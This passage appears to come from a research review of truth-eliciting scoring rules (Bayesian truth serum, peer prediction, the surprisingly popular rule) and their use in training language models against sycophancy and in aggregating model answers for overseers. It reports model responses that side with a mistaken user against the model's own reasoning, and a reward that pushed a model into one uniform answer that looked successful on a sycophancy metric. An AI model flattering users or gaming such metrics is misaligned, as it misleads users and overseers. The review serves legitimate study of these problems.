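BTS reduced false claims even when people had a direct financial reason to make them. It had little effect on how often people recognised real items, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to say yes. People under BTS also took nearly a minute longer over the first questionnaire, which suggests that some of the improvement came from answering more carefully, not just more honestly.

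Most of these people had heard that honesty would score higher, and the announcement alone may have influenced them. Weaver and Prelec checked this with 27 people who received BTS-based payments after each item but no explanation and no request to be honest. These participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter their rate was slightly below that of the people who had received an explanation. This is encouraging for language models, which also learn from rewards without an explanation. But the payments were based on the scores of an earlier, mostly honest group, so the test doesn't show that a group would become honest if everyone were learning at once and each person's score depended on the others' answers.

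The first experiment suggests that it might not. Weaver and Prelec also computed BTS scores for the people who were paid extra for claiming recognition and had no incentive to be honest. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, and denying it only 0.08. False claims scored well because they were more common than the group predicted, and BTS rewards any such answer, honest or not. People who didn't think of themselves as exaggerating may have failed to expect it of others.

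BTS also rewards sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, about half of the people paid by BTS alone said they recognised "interjunction", a made-up linguistic term that resembles "interjection", and 43% said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that doesn't exist. The rates were about the same without BTS. People probably believed these answers, and rewarding honesty does not correct a shared error.

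Two other tests compared BTS with alternatives. When everyone earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for people paid by BTS. In a vote on whether each participant should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, 44% were in favour when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but came with BTS payments.

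Prelec and two colleagues had also used BTS to ask psychologists at major American universities about questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, so the scores determined donations to charity. Of those offered BTS incentives, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% of the others. Similarly, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, compared with 15.6% of the others. The rates barely differed for several common practices. Nobody knows the true rates, so we can only infer that the higher admissions are more honest, but the inference is reasonable because the increase was larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend.

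### Variants for small groups and for answers without predictions

With only three respondents, there are priors under which BTS makes lying profitable. Robust BTS fixes this for yes-or-no questions and works with any group of at least three. It scores each respondent using two others, a reference and a peer:

1. The overseer takes the reference's prediction that the peer will say "yes".
2. If the respondent says "yes", the overseer raises that prediction by a certain amount. If the respondent says "no", the overseer lowers it by the same amount.
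3. The overseer pays the respondent according to how well the adjusted prediction matches the peer's answer, using a quadratic rule like the Brier score. The respondent's own prediction earns a similar payment.

Suppose the reference predicts a 60% chance that the peer says "yes", and the adjustment is 20 points, so a respondent's "yes" moves the prediction to 80% and a "no" moves it to 40%. An honest respondent who says "yes" has evidence for "yes" that the reference didn't have when making the prediction. Their own estimate of the chance that the peer says "yes" is therefore above 60%, which is closer to 80% than to 40%. The reverse holds for an honest "no".

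The respondent earns the most when the adjusted prediction matches the peer's answer, so a group can earn more by always giving the same answer. A randomised form of Robust BTS removes this gain by fixing the total payment to the group.

In Peer Truth Serum, a variant for crowdsourcing, the overseer publishes an estimate R of how common each answer is instead of asking respondents for predictions. A respondent who matches a peer on answer x receives an amount proportional to 1/R(x), and one who doesn't match receives nothing. The overseer then subtracts a constant from every payment, including payments of zero. If R is 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no", a match on "yes" might pay 1.33 and a match on "no" 4, before a constant of 1 is subtracted. Someone who knows nothing beyond R expects zero from either answer. Someone whose own experience makes them think that 35% of people will say "no" expects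 0.40 from saying "no" and −0.13 from saying "yes".

This works if each respondent's own view raises the probability of their honest answer, relative to R, more than it raises the probability of any other answer. Respondents can also collude by all saying "no", in which case each receives a net 3 until the overseer updates R.

### Sixty-four samples from one model

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as the reward in GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, so the 64 responses in a group, all from one model, serve as the respondents. Training needs no answer key or second model.

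The dataset has 1,000 true-or-false questions, drafted with ChatGPT and checked by hand, each paired with a user's remark that favours one answer. One question is whether Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar, and the user remarks, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital." The prompt also gives the model a random role, such as school teacher or conspiracy theorist. Each response contains reasoning, an answer, and a prediction of the percentage of people on Earth who would say "true".

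That prediction concerns people, but the score compares it with the model's own 64 answers. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses correctly say "true" about Naypyidaw and 24 go along with the user. What each answer earns depends on what the responses predict:

| Predicted share of "true" | Information score for "true" (correct) | Information score for "false" (the user's view) |
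|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.25 | 0.63 |

If the model predicts that most people know the capital, the score rewards sycophantic responses, just as it would have rewarded false claims in Weaver and Prelec's exaggerating group. Mytsyk and colleagues print three such responses about Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia. In all three, the model concludes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital but answers "false", and it predicts that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". In a group of 63 responses like these and one correct response, the correct one would have an information score of about −3.9, and the others about 2.2.

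The prediction score is supposed to prevent this. It rewards predictions that are close to the group's actual answers, so in time the model should stop overestimating the share of correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to increase sycophancy until then. Sycophancy did rise temporarily in four of the five training runs that used BTS scores, but they caution that the rise could be noise.

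But if every response predicts the group's answers perfectly, the information score is zero for both answers, as in the middle row. The method therefore discourages sycophancy only if the model cannot predict with certainty how its other responses will answer, and each response's own conclusion influences its prediction.

### The theorems on sycophancy

To prove anything about a single model, Mytsyk and colleagues have to define its private signals. They treat each response as having its own signal, drawn at random from the model's belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers. An honest response reports its signal, while a sycophantic one ignores it and repeats the user's view.

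They prove that, when the two parts of the score have equal weight, a response scores highest when its prediction is honest, whatever answer it gives. In a very large group, a sycophantic answer then has a lower expected reward than an honest one, whether the other responses are all honest or some are sycophantic too. Adopting a common rule for answering also cannot raise the group's information score above the level it would reach with honest answers.

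Earlier theorems needed private signals to be independent given the true answer. These theorems need independence only given the model and prompt, which holds for responses sampled from one model. But those responses are evidence of what the model believes, and the theorems do not connect that belief to the truth. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the reward "would preserve the error".

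The result about sycophantic answers also holds only on average across questions. In one of their examples, 90% of honest responses would agree with the user anyway, while the predicted rate of agreement is close to 50%. Always agreeing then scores 0.59, compared with an average of 0.37 for honesty. On a question where only 10% of honest responses would agree with the user, always agreeing scores −1.61, while honesty again averages 0.37. Averaged over the two questions, honesty scores much higher. Mytsyk and colleagues consider the first case less harmful because the model already believes what the user says.

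The proof requires a very large group, which a group of 64 only approximates. The theorems also don't show that training will reduce sycophancy, because they compare rewards without accounting for how GRPO uses them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may distort these rewards, as it does in forecasting.

### Fewer changed answers under pressure

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Mytsyk and colleagues asked it 100 new questions, each with and without the user's remark, and counted how often the remark changed its answer. They used an ordinary prompt and did not ask the model for a prediction.

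| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change when the user's remark is added | 23% | 4% |
| Accuracy with the remark | 80% | 93% |
| Accuracy without the remark | 97% | 95% |

Before training, the remark turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. After training, it turned 3 right answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right. With the prompt from training, which does ask for a prediction, the share of answers that changed fell from 26% to 7%, and accuracy with the remark rose from 73% to 93%.

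These answers count as hidden knowledge because the model already answered almost every question correctly when no user pressured it. BTS training made it give those answers under pressure too, without using an answer key.

However, the printed reasoning suggests that some of the changed answers weren't sycophancy. In one response about Ulaanbaatar, the model notes that the user is wrong to call Erdenet the capital, and so concludes that the answer is "false". When asked whether pregnant women should take vitamin supplements, it decides that the user's warning about birth defects is false and answers "false", although the answer to the question is "true". Mytsyk and colleagues read such cases as the model following the user against its own reasoning, but it seems to have judged the user's remark instead of the question. If this confusion was common, part of the improvement came from learning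 which statement to judge, which is useful but has less to do with honesty.

They also trained the model on conversations in which a user objects several times. In a test of 200 five-turn conversations, the model held its position for an average of 3.56 turns before its first lapse, up from 2.78. Some of this improvement came from better formatting, since unreadable answers count as lapses and the number of conversations with an unreadable answer fell from 50 to 20.

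### Which part of the score matters

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with different parts of the reward. The table shows percentage-point changes on the 100 test questions, with the ordinary prompt.

| Reward | Change in share of changed answers | Change in accuracy with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, equal weights | −19 | +13 |
| Both scores, prediction counts double | −21 | +16 |
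| Both scores, information counts double | −14 | +12 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness, from an answer key | −18 | +17 |

The full BTS reward worked about as well as a reward based on an answer key, even though it doesn't use one. The information score alone made the model much worse. It rewards answers that are more common than predicted, which makes them more common still. Because it doesn't also reward accurate predictions, an answer can stay more common than predicted until every response gives it. With the training prompt, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question and was right 49% of the time. Its rate of changed answers was then zero, so an overseer who measured only sycophancy would have considered the training a complete success.

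The result for the prediction score alone is harder to explain, since that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested hypotheses. One is that the training prompt, which describes a reward for answers that are more common than expected, affects the model's answers even when the reward doesn't. The other is that responses with the majority answer also contain better predictions.

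Under the second explanation, the prediction score would be an indirect form of majority voting. Suppose 40 responses say "true" and predict that 70% of responses will say so, while 24 say "false" and predict that 50% will say "true". The actual share is 62.5%, so the first group scores −0.013 and the second −0.032. Training then reinforces everything about the higher-scoring responses, including the answer "true". SmolLM3 was right on 80% of questions under pressure even before training, so strengthening the more common answer would usually help. Mytsyk and colleagues know of no one who has tried rewarding the majority answer directly to reduce sycophancy, so it remains unclear how much BTS adds to a simple vote.

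They did test the variants of BTS, again on SmolLM3 and with the ordinary prompt:

| Reward | Pays more for rarer answers | Change in share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| BTS | Yes | −19 |
| Peer Truth Serum | Yes | −15 |
| Robust BTS | No | +11 |
| Randomised Robust BTS | No | 0 |

Peer Truth Serum used the model's own past answers to each question as its estimate R. It reduced changed answers by 24 points with the BTS training prompt, which this model had not trained on. That was a larger reduction than BTS itself produced. Robust BTS has the stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups, but it made the model more sycophantic with the ordinary prompt and hardly changed its sycophancy with the BTS training prompt.

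Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward reduces sycophancy when it is higher for rarer answers. Only the two methods with such a reward worked, and a reward for matching a peer doesn't penalise a group that is drifting towards the user's view. But Robust BTS may have failed because it is much noisier, since it scores each response against two others instead of all 64. The prediction score also counts against the conjecture, because it gives no extra reward for rare answers and still reduced sycophancy.

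### Other models and cheaper methods

The large reduction in changed answers mostly didn't carry over to other models. The table shows changes in percentage points, except for the conversations, where changes are measured in number of turns.

| Model | Changed answers, ordinary prompt | Changed answers, training prompt | Turns before first lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19 | −19 | +0.79 |
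| Phi-3-mini | −9 | −12 | +1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1 | −9 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2 | −3 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3 | −1 | +0.62 |

On the true-or-false questions, only the two SmolLM3 changes and Phi-3's change with the training prompt were statistically significant. The results look better on the conversations, where all five models improved, three of them significantly. Qwen3 had less room to improve because it changed only 10% of its answers to begin with.

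The Phi-3 result also depended on an answer key. Phi-3 eventually gave the same answers with and without the user's remark, apparently by giving one answer to every question. The automatic rule for choosing the best version of the model would have picked a version that did this, so the researchers used accuracy to pick an earlier one, which an overseer without any known answers couldn't have done. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest looking for unusually uniform answers, which might serve as a warning.

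BTS training also took about 80 times as much computation as two supervised methods, with each training step generating 64 responses to one question. One of these methods trains the model on correct answers to questions with user opinions attached. It reduced changed answers to 1%, compared with 4% for BTS. The other adjusts only the parts of the model most responsible for sycophancy. It reduced changed answers to 3% but made the model less accurate with a different prompt.

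Someone with 800 labelled questions would therefore do better with the first of these methods. BTS is meant for questions without labels. Smaller groups might reduce its cost, but nobody has tested this. Every result comes from a single training run, and the true-or-false figures are based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Was the user ever right?

The user is wrong in every true-or-false example that Mytsyk and colleagues print. A model that always contradicted its users would answer every question like these correctly, so high accuracy under pressure can't show whether a model is honest or has just been made contrarian.

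The conversations have the same gap, since the user never makes a good point that the model should accept. In one set the user defends a stereotype, and in another the user assumes something false. The third set consists of debates with no correct answer, where a model would score perfectly by repeating whatever it said first and would fail if it changed its mind for a good reason.

The reward gives a model no direct reason to contradict the user. The BTS formula doesn't include the user's view, and an answer opposing it earns more only if it is more common than predicted. The accuracy figures are also some evidence that SmolLM3 didn't learn to always contradict the user. After training, it got five questions wrong when there was no remark. If the user was wrong on all five, always contradicting the user would have made all five answers right once the remark was added, but SmolLM3 got only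 one of them right.

Five questions are too few to detect a milder tendency, such as giving too little weight to anything a user says. A better test would include questions that the model gets wrong on its own, with a user who supplies the correct answer. BTS training might well make a model worse on these, because it teaches the model to keep its original answer.

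## The surprisingly popular rule: finding answers the majority missed

The surprisingly popular rule uses popularity predictions to select the group's answer, whereas BTS uses them to determine what each respondent earns. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed the rule for questions that most respondents get wrong.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, so they say yes. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. The rule has three steps:

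1. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what percentage of respondents will say "yes".
2. The overseer averages the predictions.
3. The overseer picks the answer whose actual share of the votes is higher than its average predicted share.

People who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, and people who said "no" expected to be in the minority, so both groups predicted a high share of "yes" votes. The actual share was lower, so the rule picked "no". The same people also answered whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. "Yes" was more common than predicted, so the rule picked the majority answer.

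With two options, the rule picks the answer with the higher information score under BTS, apart from a small difference that arises because the rule uses the ordinary mean of people's predictions and BTS uses the geometric mean.

### Why the right answer tends to be surprising

Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would if it were. Respondents know both figures but not which case is real, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it even though most people say "yes" in either case.

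The proof for two options generalises this example. Let a be the share of votes that the correct answer actually gets, and c the share it would get if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule,

a / c = (odds that the answer is correct, given one vote for it) / (odds before seeing any vote).

People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so a vote for an answer raises the odds that it is correct. This means that a, the share of people who vote for the correct answer, is larger than c, the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. A respondent who gives the correct answer a probability of p predicts that its share will be p × a + (1 − p) × c, which is less than a unless the respondent is certain. The correct answer is therefore more popular than respondents predict on average.

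Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with idealised versions of the two questions. In both, two-thirds of respondents say "yes" with 67% confidence and one-third say "no" with 83% confidence, but the correct answers differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before anyone sees evidence | 58% | 33% |
| Share who say "yes" if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
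| Share who say "yes" if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average predicted share | 81% | 42% |
| Answer the rule picks | No | Yes |

The proof assumes a very large group whose private signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. It also assumes that respondents know how the votes would split for each possible true answer. With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a longer formula that also uses what the supporters of each answer predict about votes for the other answers.

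In practice, the rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to miss it. Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers find the duplicated patients in the medical paper. They realise that few colleagues will search the data files, so they predict that 20% of reviewers will report a serious flaw. The other 70 think the paper is sound and predict 5%. The average prediction is 9.5%, well below the actual 30%, so the rule picks "serious flaw".

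### The first experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers. Three groups of mostly students judged statements about state capitals, and online workers answered trivia questions. Dermatologists decided whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students decided whether artworks were worth more than $30,000.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia. Where respondents also gave their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

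The state capitals were a favourable test because every statement named the state's largest city as its capital, so the same clue misled people repeatedly. The trivia questions were also fairly favourable, because the researchers chose them so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. But the online workers usually predicted a roughly even split, and if everyone predicts 50%, the rule gives the same result as majority voting.

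The art results show most clearly how the surprisingly popular rule corrects majority voting, which counts common knowledge once for every voter. Expensive artworks are rare, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess that it is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the higher price range, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, in effect choosing "expensive" when it got more votes than common knowledge alone would produce.

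The majority is often already right, which leaves the surprisingly popular rule few errors to correct. In simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86%. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, only about 40% of simulated studies found a statistically significant advantage for the rule.

### When a falsehood is surprisingly popular

Suppose 5% of respondents believe that the Moon landings were staged, and respondents predict on average that 2% will say so. The rule picks "staged" because 5% is more than 2%, even though 95% of respondents disagree. BTS would reward the mistake for the same reason.

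This can't happen in Prelec and colleagues' model, where respondents know how common the false belief would be if the landings were real, and so would never predict less than 5%. Actual people may well underestimate how many others hold a strange belief. Carelessness can have the same effect, since 5% of respondents will say "staged" if 10% of them click at random.

To the overseer, people who believe the moon landing was staged look much like people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Both groups are larger than predicted but still minorities, and may know they are minorities. The overseer could ignore answers with few votes, but would then also ignore a lone reviewer who had found the duplicated patients.

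Respondents can also manipulate the rule. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict a very low share for it, which lowers the average predicted share that its actual share must exceed. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by BTS to discourage this.

### Later tests with people

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows who will win next week's game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies of American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with figures for the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

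| Events | Respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All (students) | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 elections | All (online workers) | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 elections | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 110 elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
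| 465 basketball games | All (mostly knowledgeable fans) | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule is promising when respondents have demonstrated their knowledge. The pattern fits the theory, but the advantages are tiny. Among the quiz-tested groups, the rule got two or three more football games and three or four more elections right than majority voting did. They also describe an earlier study of the 2017 football season, in which the rule did worse than majority voting even among self-described experts.

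The rule has done much better at recovering rankings. People can't predict the popularity of every possible ranking, since even five items can be ordered in 120 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapted the rule to rankings, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extended it to long lists from which each person ranks only a few items.

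Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) present the largest dataset in *SP-Rank*. They asked 1,152 people to judge countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four or five at a time. Most also predicted how others would answer. The researchers then combined the answers into rankings of 36 or 50 items and scored them against the true order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

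When people ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.54 with one standard voting method and from 0.40 to 0.62 with another. In a different version, people picked their top three of five items and predicted a full ranking, and the score rose from 0.08 to 0.85. That comparison is less fair to ordinary voting because the votes didn't rank the three choices, while the predictions gave a full order. Some of the improvement probably came from this extra information rather than from the surprisingly popular rule.

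### Tests on language models

Language models can supply thousands of votes and predictions cheaply, so the rule is easy to try on them. An early proposal, from 2023, applied the idea to text from a single model by looking for answers that were "surprisingly likely" instead of the most probable ones. A familiar saying may be probable whatever the question, so high probability alone is weak evidence that it answers a particular one.

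In more recent work, researchers ask models directly for votes and predictions. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They drew 25 answers from each model at each of two temperatures, which control how random the answers are. They also asked the models what percentage of language models would say "yes". They compared the surprisingly popular rule with majority voting and with votes weighted by confidence or predicted popularity.

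No rule consistently improved on a single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the surprisingly popular rule changed each model's accuracy by between −1 and +2 percentage points compared with majority voting. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing. No rule was consistently best when pooling all five models' answers.

On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. This reflects the choice of questions more than the rule, because the exam's creators deliberately selected questions that leading models got wrong. Single answers from gpt-oss-120b were right only 12% of the time on these 35 questions, so the opposite of a single answer would have been right 88% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take the 80% figure as evidence that the rule's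 signal can point away from the truth. On the other three question sets, the opposite of the rule's answer did no better than chance.

For individual models, the rule's biggest improvement over majority voting on the exam questions was 5 points, or about two questions. These results don't support the claim in the paper's appendix that the rule brought large gains.

The rule also had little chance of success in the first part of the experiment. Twenty-five answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so they contain no informed minority. Changing the temperature altered the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. As in Mytsyk and colleagues' training, the prediction also didn't match the group. The model predicted what language models in general would say, but the rule compared this with the model's own 25 answers.

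The models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth, but this may still be useful. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the ICML conference version of the paper, suggests treating agreement as a possible warning that a question needs evidence, tools or a human check.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu (2026) tested the rule and several versions of BTS on a panel of four different models, which judged 871 code review items. All of these methods were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, a statistically significant difference. A test with 150 general questions showed the same pattern. However, the BTS versions reduced calibration error by 21 to 32%. Liu's explanation is that the models largely share their training data, and that the adjustments that lower accuracy also moderate overconfident scores. On this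 evidence, the overseer should choose the answer by majority vote and use BTS to estimate how much to trust it.

The size of the panel may also matter. With four models, each vote counts for 25%. If the models predict 80% agreement and three of them agree, the majority answer gets only 75% of the votes, so the dissenter's answer wins. This gives a lot of influence to any model that disagrees, whether or not it knows more. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt* (2026) avoids the standard rule for this reason. It combines three models' marks using a variant that uses only their predictions, and treats the results as exploratory.

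### Turning the rule around

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that majority voting beats the surprisingly popular rule in their setting, and that an inverted version of the rule beats both. They derive the models' predictions from how often each pair of models agrees across many questions, rather than asking the models for them. If two models agree on 90% of questions, a "yes" from one counts as a 90% prediction that the other will say "yes".

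The original rule compares an answer's votes with the number that the models' actual answers predict. The inverted rule compares them with the number that would be predicted if every model had given a different answer. This isn't the same as picking the opposite of the original rule's choice. With two options, the formulas simplify to weighted votes:

- Majority voting gives every model the same weight.
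- The surprisingly popular rule weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others.
- The inverted rule weights each model by how often it agrees with the others.

Inversion helps here because Ai and colleagues assume that the models do no worse than chance and make independent errors. Under those assumptions, accurate models agree with the others more often, so weighting by agreement favours the accurate ones.

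In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The accurate models agree with the others two-thirds of the time on average, and the guessers agree half the time. The surprisingly popular rule therefore gives the accurate models a weight of 1/3 each and the guessers 1/2 each, so it picks the wrong answer. The inverted rule gives the accurate models 2/3 each and picks the right one. Over all possible votes, the inverted rule is always right, majority voting is right 87.5% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 75%.

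The theorem compares the correct answer's average lead under each rule, which isn't quite the same as accuracy, but the rules came out in the same order when simulations measured accuracy. With two options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the inverted rule was right 90.5% of the time, majority voting 85.1% and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

This is consistent with Prelec and colleagues' proof. Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer options and estimate agreement across many questions. This discards the information that most people will say "yes" about Philadelphia in particular, so the rule has no common misconception to correct.

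Which rule is best depends on why the models agree, and the order can also reverse when models share errors. Suppose two models are copies of each other and are right 60% of the time, while two others make independent errors and are right 80% of the time. The inverted rule gives the copies the most weight because they always agree, so it is right 60% of the time. Majority voting is right 72% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule, which discounts the copies, is right 83% of the time.

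Ai and colleagues extend their theorems to a more general setting that doesn't assume independent errors. In tests with four fairly strong models from different families, their inverted rule did slightly better than majority voting, scoring 73.3% against 72.2% on people's preferences between answers and 90.0% against 89.3% on MMLU. On the MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time and the inverted rule 18.7%. Another of their methods, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, did best on these questions but was still right only 24.8% of the time.

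### How often models make the same mistake

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, because there are only three wrong options and sometimes only a few models were wrong, but it is still far more than independent errors would produce.

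A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which beat 11 of the models but not the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because with 15 models and four options, some model will often be right by luck. Majority voting was also the only rule they tested, and they didn't ask any model to predict the others' answers.

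Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two different prompts. With an error correlation of 0.21, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

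More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from different companies, the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised this measure from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time with the weaker models and 90.0% without them, but the panel of three did best at 93.3%.

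Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 3.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one kind of classifier trained on the models' internal states. With that classifier, shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, it was slightly higher across families. Choosing more accurate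 models can therefore matter more than choosing less similar ones.

They also offer a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The overseer asks both models about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check doesn't detect the error.

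One possible cause of shared errors is a bias towards popular options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when they were wrong, they tended to choose options with more Wikipedia page views. People make the same kind of mistake when they choose Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania because it is well known. Models with similar training data will tend to make this mistake on the same questions.

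Shared knowledge explains only part of the agreement between models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their general preferences for particular letters would explain, with correlations as high as 0.35. The models seem to react similarly to the same irrelevant details, like the two reviewers in the peer prediction example who followed the number of authors.

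### Where voting across models works

Voting can still help when many different wrong answers are possible. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) generated 12 solutions to each problem with Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. One method took the model's most common answer. Another had four models from different companies each solve the problem once, then picked the answer that most of them gave.

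| Benchmark | One model's most common answer | Most common answer across models | All models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point improvement amounts to six problems. The gain was also clear on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems. The improvement on GPQA was too small to be statistically significant.

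Some of the benefit could come from adding stronger models to the panel. Ning Liu checked this by comparing panels of similar accuracy and attributed the benefit mainly to less correlated errors. Answers from four different models also did better than 32 answers from one model.

These results conflict less with Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' than they appear to. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong often give different wrong numbers, while correct solutions all give the same one. On a yes-or-no question, all the models that fail must give the same wrong answer. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. The questions overseers most need help with, such as whether a paper has a serious flaw, often have this form.

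The surprisingly popular rule was designed for situations where a minority has better information and knows that the others lack it. None of these experiments deliberately created that situation. Two of the hardest Colombian law questions depended on a government resolution that no model could see. To create the situation, researchers could give such a document to three of fifteen models, tell those three that the rest don't have it, and ask all fifteen to predict the vote.

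## Measuring information against what the overseer already knows

If three of fifteen models have a document that the others lack, a peer-based scheme can reward them for using it, because each one's report helps predict the other two's. But a model that is the only one to have the document gets no reward for reporting the document's contents.

### Knowledge that no peer shares

Suppose a model reviewing the medical paper knows two things. X is that all the patients came from one hospital, which its peers have also noticed. Y is that several hundred patients appear twice, which no peer has noticed. If P is a peer's answer, the mutual information that sets the model's average reward has two parts:

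I(X, Y; P) = I(X; P) + I(Y; P | X).

The second part is how much Y helps somebody who already knows X to predict the peer's answer. Here it is zero, so the model gets the same average reward whether or not it reports the duplicated patients.

Qiu and colleagues concede this in conference slides about their method. They suggest making the group of models large and diverse, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with a given piece of information, but they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

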